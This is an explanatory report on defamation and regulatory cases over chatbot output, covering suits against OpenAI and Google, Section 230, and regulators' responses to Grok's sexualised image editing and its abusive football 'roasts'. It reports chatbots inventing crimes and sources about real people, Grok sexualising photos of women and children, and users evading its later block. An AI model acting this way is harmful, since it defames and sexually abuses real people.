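State law governs defamation in the United States, and the details vary by state. Generally, the plaintiff must prove a false statement of fact, its publication to someone else, fault by the defendant, and damage.

Falsity is usually the easiest element to prove against a chatbot, because anyone can look up whether a lawsuit or a conviction exists. An American plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement is false, at least on matters of public concern, whereas Campact could leave it to xAI to support Grok's claim. Cases are harder when a chatbot combines true statements in a misleading way. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing accurately described the educator's career and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison",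 which was true of the other man. A court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

Publication can be hard to prove when the chat was private. If a person types his own name into a chatbot, screenshots of the answer don't prove publication. He needs evidence that somebody else received the statement.

The main obstacle for plaintiffs is proving fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over an advertisement that contained errors about how police treated civil rights protesters. The Supreme Court held that public officials can't win damages for a falsehood about their official conduct without proving **actual malice**, and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, which means publishing despite serious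 doubts. It doesn't require spite. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence.

Suppose a newspaper prints that Anna Berg, now a senator, stole €40,000. Her lawyers can ask the reporter what he had read and the editor whether she believed him. If a chatbot generates the accusation, perhaps nobody at the company saw it before the user did. As with threats, a person must have had the required state of mind. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that a plaintiff suing an institution must eventually prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole.

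Damage can mean lost customers, a worse reputation or distress. Some states presume damage when the accusation is serious enough, such as an accusation of a crime. On matters of public concern, though, the First Amendment allows presumed damages only if the plaintiff proves actual malice. Otherwise, the plaintiff needs evidence of a real loss.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Only one of the suits described here has been decided on the evidence. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, but on 19 May 2025 a Georgia trial court granted the company summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial when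 the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

The court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact. As Quinn Emanuel recounts, ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms warned that answers might be inaccurate. The journalist had also seen the chatbot make things up before, and he had the real complaint. He testified that within about 90 minutes he had found the answer was untrue.

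This gives only narrow support to disclaimers as a general defence. The most persuasive warnings were specific to the document the journalist had asked about, and he was unusually well placed to catch the error. A stranger who comes across a Grok reply on X may have read no warning and have no document to check it against. The Munich court entirely rejected a similar defence from Google.

Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI had released a product it knew could produce false statements. The court found that this was neither actual malice nor negligence, and it gave weight to an expert's unrebutted evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. There is a good reason for this part of the ruling, because every language model sometimes produces falsehoods, and the opposite rule would make every developer liable for every damaging error, which is close to liability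 without fault. But the ruling gives companies little incentive to look for errors about particular people, since a company's legal position is strongest when it knows that its model makes errors in general but doesn't know of any about the person suing.

The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He testified that he had suffered no actual loss, and the court found he couldn't recover presumed or punitive damages either. techyes attributes his defeat to a failure to prove actual malice, but he would have lost even without that requirement. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, so the company had not ignored an earlier complaint.

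### Wolf River's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a case with nearly the opposite facts. It sued Google in March 2025 under its legal name, LTL LED. The company says an AI Overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River also alleges that the pages Google cited didn't support the claim.

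The readers in this case were members of the public deciding whether to buy solar panels. They had no complaint at hand to check the statement against, and the links beside it would have made it look researched. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, a kind of loss Walters didn't have. Wolf River's total claim is far larger, between $110 million and $210 million, and most of that would have to rest on harm that is harder to trace to a search result.

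If the courts treat Wolf River as a private company rather than a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence. Its lawyers could then ask whether a careful company, before displaying the accusation, would have checked that at least one cited page mentioned a suit by the attorney general. No court has answered that question. A federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 without deciding whether Google was liable. Wolf River's account of the cancellations also remains an allegation.

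### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck complained to Google before he complained to Meta. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and would supply arguments for executing Starbuck. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned.

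Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025 for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He is suing over 22 statements, all from between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he raped a minor, abused an ex-wife (who doesn't exist) and shot a man in the leg, and four of them place him at the January 6 riot. Google has not argued that any of them is true. Its spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, and Claims Journal also describes the case as one about Bard, but all 22 statements date from long after Google had folded Bard into its Gemini chatbot.

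On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage a Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations and asks whether he could conceivably win, a test that is easier to meet than the federal one. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. She also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that it can.

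#### Who read the statements

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 statements. One of his two answers was that people had approached him. A woman asked whether assault allegations she had found through Google's AI were true, and another person believed, also because of Google's AI, that he had taken part in the riot. His lawyer accepted that these people would probably have to be named and questioned later.

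The other answer came from Google's AI, which Starbuck says admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was accusing the software of constantly making things up, then relying on it as a witness. Adams replied that she couldn't assume in Google's favour that the AI had never told the truth. She also let Starbuck rely on another supposed admission, that Google had built in a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people its executives disagreed with.

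Both admissions will probably be weak evidence once Google has to produce its records. They concern things a chatbot normally cannot check, as did Grok's remarks about its own filters in July 2025, and a chatbot can generate an exact figure as easily as a vague one. Testimony from the two people who approached Starbuck would be better evidence, if his lawyers can find them.

#### What Walters didn't settle

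Google cited *Walters* to argue that warnings prevent reasonable readers from believing an AI's answers. Adams distinguished that case mainly because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides exchanged evidence. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention a disclaimer, Google hadn't put one in evidence, and she couldn't tell what people had seen when they read the statements about him. She also noted that Delaware doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google can still raise the disclaimer defence later in the case.

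Google argued that Tennessee law, which doesn't presume harm, applied to damages. Adams didn't need to choose between the states' laws, because she found Starbuck's distress sufficient under Tennessee law as well. He had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he hadn't committed.

Her reasoning on actual malice depends heavily on the case being at an early stage. She listed circumstances that can support an inference of malice, including an invented story and a refusal to correct a known error, and observed that Starbuck accuses Google's AI of fabricating its sources. The inference is strong for a human author, since a reporter who invents a source knows he has done it, but a language model can generate a non-existent newspaper article without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) describes how ChatGPT accused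 the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post report that didn't exist. At trial, Starbuck would have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, and fabricated sources alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### Why a complaint changes the case

Starbuck has stronger evidence in two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. A company that has never heard of an error can say, as OpenAI did, that nobody there knew the answer would be false, but it can't say so after receiving a complaint about the same claim.

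This matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper. Courts generally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a letter that arrives after a newspaper has printed a story can't prove what the editor knew. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. If it generates the riot accusation on 27 August, the company has already been told, in a letter of 12 August, that the accusation is false, and the plaintiff can sue over the later answer.

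Starbuck still has to prove what his complaint alleges. Judge Adams had not seen his letters, but she allowed for the possibility that they listed the same 22 claims and reached people who could have acted. If they mentioned only the riot, they would be weak evidence that anyone at Google knew about the invented shooting. Google also pointed out that the letters went to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams wasn't convinced this mattered, since lawyers may be among the people who police the output, but Starbuck will still have to identify someone who knew and failed to act.

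James Keene's suit in Illinois may test the argument sooner. Keene was an FBI informant while in prison for a drug offence, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and later as the murderer of three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained on 27 and 31 May and after 27 June. According to Keene, Google apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error. He says that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence.

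In September 2026 a federal judge let part of Keene's case proceed. The judge treated him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice, and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October to add further statements from that summer and autumn. Some of these, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", are closer to the truth than the murder claim and will be harder to win on. The first page of the complaint asks for at least $2.5 million in damages, but a later page asks for "$250.000.000".

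A company may not be able to correct a specific error. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have done so, but Adams found no authority requiring him to. A company can at least remove a person's name from all answers, as Starbuck says Meta did, but this deletes accurate information along with the false, and someone with a real criminal record would also want it. Nor does a complaint letter prove that a statement is false, because people also complain about true statements. The case for holding an operator responsible after notice is strongest when the error is easy to check, as in Wolf River's case, where an employee could have checked for the alleged lawsuit in a few minutes.

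### Whose words are they?

None of this would matter much if Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected chatbots' answers, because a company could then ignore Starbuck's letters. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally held that the law shields a platform from defamation claims over its users' posts, even after someone has told it the posts are false.

The protection covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The argument depends on the definition of that term, which Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, gives as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two companies can therefore be providers of the same text, and a company that helped create a statement can't treat it as wholly someone else's.

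Supporters of immunity argue that other people wrote the text a model was trained on and the pages it retrieves, and that a user typed the question. On this view the chatbot is an elaborate search tool, and courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's sites. Courts have also asked whether a platform materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and an operator can say that it supplied a neutral tool that handles all questions in the same way. Supporters add that without immunity, the cost of defending even weak suits would push companies to block questions about living people.

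The opposing argument is stronger when the model has invented the accusation. If none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River, neither another provider nor the user supplied that claim. Google's software composed it, and being responsible "in part" is enough under the definition. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI-generated text might fall outside the statute, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. When Meta's rules came out, Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it, although she thought the legal answer was still open.

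Immunity is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a user's post accurately and attributes it, because the operator has then added little to the accusation. A summary falls in between, particularly if it drops a qualification such as "allegedly" and presents a rumour as fact. The operator perhaps has its best argument when a user dictates a sentence word for word, as people did with Tay, because the user provided the information.

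No American court has settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots' defamatory output. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds, and the three arguments Google made for dismissing Starbuck's suit didn't include Section 230. Google may doubt the defence, or it may be keeping it for later. The defence became less useful in California and other western states in August 2026, when their federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in a case about social media that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon criticise the ruling in *section 230*, arguing that the law's main benefit had been to end bad cases before they became expensive.

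If courts decide that operators create their chatbots' answers, users who repost those answers and platforms that host them could be better protected. Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI's falsehood may face a claim. But Section 230 covers users as well as platforms, and courts have applied it to people who pass on what others wrote. An X user who merely reposts a false Grok reply could argue that xAI provided the content. X could try the same defence for hosting the reply, provided a court treated X as separate from xAI.

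## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators' response

By the end of 2025, Grok's written replies had led to a German injunction against its operator over one sentence, blocking orders in Turkey and several letters from legislators. Users then discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs. Britain's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation two weeks after the feature's launch, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. The episode has led to more formal action than any other involving a chatbot built into a platform, so this report includes it even though it concerns images rather than text.

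### Eleven days of image editing

Grok's image-editing feature went live on X on 29 December 2025. A single public reply to a stranger's holiday photograph, such as "@grok put her in a bikini", was enough for Grok to post the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then distribute it somewhere else.

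The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and from this estimated a total of about 3 million. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of posts.

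CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. If the sample was random, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add further error. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images could therefore show consenting adults or people who don't exist. This weakens the total as a measure of abuse, but it matters much less for the images of children, who can't consent.

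X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), the company limited image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

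X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still up, including a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had edited to put her in a bikini. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that when X removed a post, the image stayed accessible at its direct address. The non-profit AI Forensics also found users getting round the block through Grok's own website and its image tool, Grok Imagine, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*.

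Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured how much sexualised imagery remained on X itself. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to fetch the newest exchanges from Grok's replies page at random times. They collected two million conversations, and Grok generated an image in about 50,000 of them. A model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 as cases where a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. With human annotation, the researchers estimated the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images. Users mostly asked for edits to clothing, such as a more revealing outfit. About 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

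Comparing this 3% with CCDH's 65% does not show that the restrictions worked, because CCDH counted every sexualised image and the Delft researchers counted only real people sexualised without consent. Volumes make a slightly better comparison. If Grok was still posting about 314,000 replies a day, the rate that Mei and colleagues measured in autumn 2025, the Delft sample implies somewhat more than 200 such images a day. CCDH's figures for early January come to about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Even with the different definitions, that is a very large fall, but 200 a day is still a lot given that X had announced it had stopped them.

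### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to analyse the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Platforms do this every year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A platform that plans to give the public an image editor therefore needs to assess in writing, before releasing it, what people will do with it.

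The Commission can ask whether X foresaw the problem and what X did about it, without having to settle who the author was. The same was true of Poland's complaint over Grok's text in July 2025.

The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's functions before launching them. The Commission also widened an older investigation, from December 2023, into how X recommends posts.

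X's own risk reports seem to weaken its position on the first issue. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle writes that none of the platform's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok falls outside its assessment because a different company develops it. Vergnolle rejects this after examining the corporate and technical links, and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. Her conclusion is easy to accept for the @grok account, which only answers people on X, but would need more argument for the standalone app.

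The Commission has recently been strict about inadequate risk assessments. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that Temu's assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of information about its own service, and it called Meta's assessment of the risks to under-13s "incomplete and arbitrary" (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Sarah K writes for CCDH, which wants tough enforcement, but the decisions are the Commission's own. An assessment that leaves out Grok entirely would be harder to defend than Temu's or Meta's.

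As of December 2026 the Grok case is pending, and the Commission is not known to have issued preliminary findings, which would be the next formal step. X could then inspect the file and reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can impose interim measures in the meantime, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, but it isn't known to have done so. This pace is ordinary for the DSA. On 3 December the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's €120 million fine of December 2025, for matters such as advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, took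 two years.

### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also regulates a company's systems more than individual posts, but its duties are more specific. A service on which users share content with each other must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the worst kinds, which include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It must also minimise how long such content stays up and remove it swiftly once aware of it. These duties took effect in March 2025, nine months before X gave the public an image editor. The investigation also covers the duty to update the risk assessment before making changes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026).

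Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. It sent legally binding demands for information. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Ofcom has since narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. It found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to unverified accounts, though only under specific conditions that had little to do with the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, without making a finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case remained open at the start of December. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which comes before a final decision,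 but planned an update before the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

#### When the Act covers what a chatbot makes

Ofcom is investigating X and not xAI because of how Parliament defined the services the Act covers. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the illegal-content duties apply to its output only if users share it with each other or find it through a search. The same fake picture of a woman is therefore regulated when @grok posts it in a thread, but mostly unregulated when the standalone Grok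 app shows it to one person. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, but was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule that requires age checks for pornography.

The same distinction applies to text. Grok's violent posts about Will Stancil appeared in public threads, while Gemini's message telling a student to die appeared in a private chat. The duties would probably not cover Gemini's message unless it had come from a web search.

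The Act is also difficult to apply when Grok produces abuse that the user didn't ask for. Section 55 treats content as user-generated if a user makes it with an automated tool, which fits a person who tells Grok to undress someone. It can also treat a bot as a user, but only if the platform doesn't control the bot. When someone asks "who is this lady?" and Grok adds an antisemitic remark, it is less obvious that the user generated the remark. X could argue that neither rule covers unprompted abuse by its own bot, and Ofcom could answer that the user still used the tool to get the reply.

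The government promised on 16 February to close the gap for standalone chatbots, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It did this through the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April. The act gives ministers the power to bring chatbots under the illegal-content duties by regulation, but doesn't do so itself. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* says the power covers any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. During the debates, Baroness Kidron objected that the clause never defined a chatbot, left everything to ministers' discretion and covered only illegal material. She also pointed out that the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints and that the police don't recognise a chatbot as a person, so a child harmed by a chatbot has nowhere to go for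 help, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

Other parts of the act are more definite. It makes supplying a "nudification" tool a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that individuals can face criminal liability for failing to comply. Without such a deadline, X has been slow to act on reports. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks but quickly took down images reported for copyright infringement.

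### Virginia and Oregon sue

The United States has no general equivalent of either regime, so American officials have used older laws. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and related companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes separate but similar cases under the states' consumer-protection laws.

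The consumer protection claims focus on what the companies told the public rather than on the images themselves. Virginia accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have safeguards and enforce them. Its main example is the January 2026 announcement that Grok would stop editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, when the standalone app and website could still produce such images. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits the companies made from the violations, and a court order against further ones. Oregon makes a similar request.

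This approach avoids many of the problems in the earlier American cases. A state doesn't have to decide who authored a picture or find an employee who knew about it. Section 230 also offers less protection here, because an announcement about safeguards is the company's own statement. But because the approach punishes broken promises, it would be harder to use against a company that had promised nothing.

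Perhaps for this reason, Virginia also attacks Grok's design. It accuses the companies of stripping out standard safeguards and marketing a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It argues that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia's lawyers quote Grok's published prompts, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. xAI had started publishing prompts in May 2025 to reassure the public after the "white genocide" episode. Now that the prompts are being used as evidence against xAI, other companies may wrongly conclude that they should keep theirs private. Both complaints otherwise draw heavily on news reports, so the states will need internal records to prove what the companies knew.

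SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law. X had taken the same position, less politely, in early January. The company may well be right about the users, but its reply does not address the claim that it misdescribed its own safeguards.

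Private plaintiffs had sued first. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, brought her case in New York in January. Musk's company almost immediately countersued, saying X's terms required her to sue in Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people in California. One of them posted a fully clothed photograph on 2 January and found Grok's sexualised version the next day. Another, who is not said to use X, alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child. The company wants that case moved to Texas too, and paused while related criminal proceedings continue. X's terms matter to both disputes, but neither court is known to have ruled on whether the company is liable for the images.

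### Vergnolle's case against another rule

The EU responded to the scandal in part by banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect at the start of December 2026 through an amendment to the AI Act that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the ban, arguing that X already had a duty to assess Grok's risks and ignored it for years without consequence. If the Commission can't enforce the DSA over child sexual abuse material, where the illegality is least in doubt, it has little hope of enforcing it over disinformation or addictive design.

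The DSA covered every image that @grok posted in a thread on X. Before anyone added an image editor, a regulator that had read the 2025 risk report could have asked why Grok was missing from it. Some evidence also suggests that new rules achieve little by themselves. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making sexualised images, which found that a new American regulation did not suppress the activity.

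The case for the ban begins with gaps in the DSA. Its systemic-risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and most undressing apps are neither. The abuse also moved to Grok's own website after January, where X's duties are at best arguable. Even a company that meets its duty to assess and mitigate risks may still see some abuse, whereas a ban prohibits the sale of the tool itself. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technologies behind such sexualised images into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors, and argue that interventions fail when each one targets a different part of this chain without regard to the rest. In their classification, the DSA mostly governs the distribution of the images, while a ban on tools governs their creation.

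The two rules serve different purposes. The ban is worth having for the small apps and private tools, but it will probably do less about Grok. A prosecutor or regulator can easily recognise an app advertised as a way to undress classmates. The maker of a general chatbot, however, will point out that it prohibits this use and has filters against it. The argument will then be about whether the filters were good enough, which is very close to the question the Commission has been examining since January.

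### Why images moved regulators faster than text

Poland's complaint about Grok's praise for Hitler waited more than six months for a formal investigation. The images waited four weeks.

The law on the images was much more settled than the law on a chatbot's words. In Britain it was already an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create or request one. Ding and colleagues count almost 50 American state laws, as well as a federal act that requires platforms to take down reported images. Few countries tolerate sexual images of children in any form. A regulator who wants to act on a chatbot's words has to work out whether they are hateful or merely offensive, or whether a damaging claim is false, and the answer varies by country. American legislators could only write letters about MechaHitler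 because the posts were lawful in the United States.

Images are also easier to count than text. CCDH could publish a figure in the millions within two weeks of the period it studied, and a rate of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds is hard for a minister to ignore. The best comparable number for text is the 366 toxic replies that Migliarini and colleagues found among Grok's posts, which doesn't include defamation. Many of the pictures also showed real people who could complain, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, while most of the antisemitic posts of July 2025 attacked a group.

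The remedy was also simpler than it is for defamation. X could switch off or restrict image editing and keep the rest of Grok running, but removing the risk of defamatory answers would mean switching off the answers altogether.

American politics probably pushed in the same direction. The Trump administration treats the DSA as censorship. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the United States for allegedly pressing technology companies to suppress American views. A European regulator that acts against opinions in Grok's posts invites the charge of censorship, which is much harder to make when the regulator acts against sexualised images of children.

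However, timing explains some of the difference. By January 2026 the Commission had already spent six months asking X about Grok, so the earlier complaints about text may have shortened the wait over images. Regulators have also continued to act on text. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts more quickly. By October X had met the agreed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

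## Insults written at users' request in March 2026

In early March 2026, while Ofcom was still testing Grok for its investigation into the sexualised images, X users began asking the bot for "vulgar" roasts. A roast is a comic speech mocking someone who has usually agreed to it, but the targets of these roasts had not. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* found replies full of profanities about Islam and Hinduism, and over the weekend of 7 and 8 March football supporters used the bot to insult rival clubs.

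The instructions were explicit, unlike in the 2025 cases of tone mirroring. One user asked Grok for a vulgar post about Liverpool and its fans, adding "don't forget about Hillsborough and heysel, don't hold back". Grok's answer appeared on a Saturday, according to JOE's *Liverpool launch complaint over despicable post made by X AI bot Grok* (2026).

### False accusations and plain abuse

Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough, a stadium in Sheffield, that killed 97 of them. The police had made the same false accusation at the time, and the victims' families spent decades disproving it, until new inquests returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 2016. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Ian Byrne, a Labour MP who was at the match, said Grok's posts let such lies "carry on in an industrial form". Grok also insulted the city of Liverpool.

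The Liverpool forward Diogo Jota and his brother, André Silva, died in a car crash in July 2025. A user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota", and Grok accused Jota of murdering his brother, according to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026). The accusation was false, like the claim about Hillsborough, but this one came from the user.

The other disasters are less clear-cut. In 1971, 66 people died in a crush on a stairway at Ibrox, the stadium of the Glasgow club Rangers. When an account with the branding of its rival Celtic asked for something vulgar about Rangers, Grok blamed the club for the disaster. A sober version of that accusation would be defensible, because a Scottish judge found Rangers at fault in a widow's damages claim in 1974. At the Heysel stadium in Brussels, 39 people, mostly Juventus supporters, died in 1985 after Liverpool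 fans charged at them. A Belgian court later convicted 14 of those fans of manslaughter, so blaming Liverpool supporters in general would be unfair but would have some basis in fact. The Munich air disaster of 1958 killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. The press described Grok's comments on it only as vulgar, so they may have contained no factual claim.

### What X removed and what it told MPs

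Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reported that Liverpool and Manchester United had both complained to X. X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged and some others, but more were still visible on 9 March, according to Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*. GB News' *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough* reported that xAI had made no public statement by then. But Musk had written on X, "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe."

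Grok did not answer some requests for vulgar comments, which Sky News took as a possible sign that xAI had blocked certain wording. Its silence is weak evidence of a filter, because Grok had also left more than a third of the posts that tagged it unanswered in autumn 2025.

A spokesperson for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said they went against British values and decency. On Monday 9 March, Wifredo Fernández, X's head of Americas, appeared before Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee at a hearing on disinformation. The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that they discussed Grok's football posts only briefly. Fernández said he understood there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that X had "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies". He said engineers were investigating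 to make sure it didn't happen again. He didn't say how many posts X had removed or which policies they had broken, and the chair, Emily Thornberry, moved on to foreign interference without asking. Earlier she had told him that the committee couldn't find anyone who represented X in Britain.

### Which posts broke British law

The government spokesperson also said that services like Grok must prevent illegal content, "including hatred and abusive material". That wording is too broad, since abuse is not illegal in itself. Neither the department nor Ofcom named an offence. Ofcom leaves platforms to decide whether a post breaks the law and does not tell them which posts to take down.

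Grok told users who objected to the Hillsborough post that it was not hate speech under British law, because football supporters are not a protected group. This was right for the offence of stirring up hatred. But prosecutors have charged fans over "tragedy chanting", mocking a disaster such as Hillsborough at a match. They can use a public order offence that covers abusive words likely to cause distress to someone present, whatever group that person belongs to. When a user raised those cases, Grok dismissed them as a "different context". That reply has some merit, because Parliament wrote the offence with streets and crowds in mind, and it applies less easily to posts on a website.

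Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 fits better. It makes it an offence to send a grossly offensive message over a public network or to cause one to be sent, which could cover a user who gets a bot to post it. The accused must at least have known that the people concerned might find the message grossly offensive. Someone who brings up Hillsborough and writes "don't hold back" would struggle to deny that. Prosecutors apply a high threshold to such cases, though, because the right to free expression covers much offensive speech. No prosecution over the football posts has become public.

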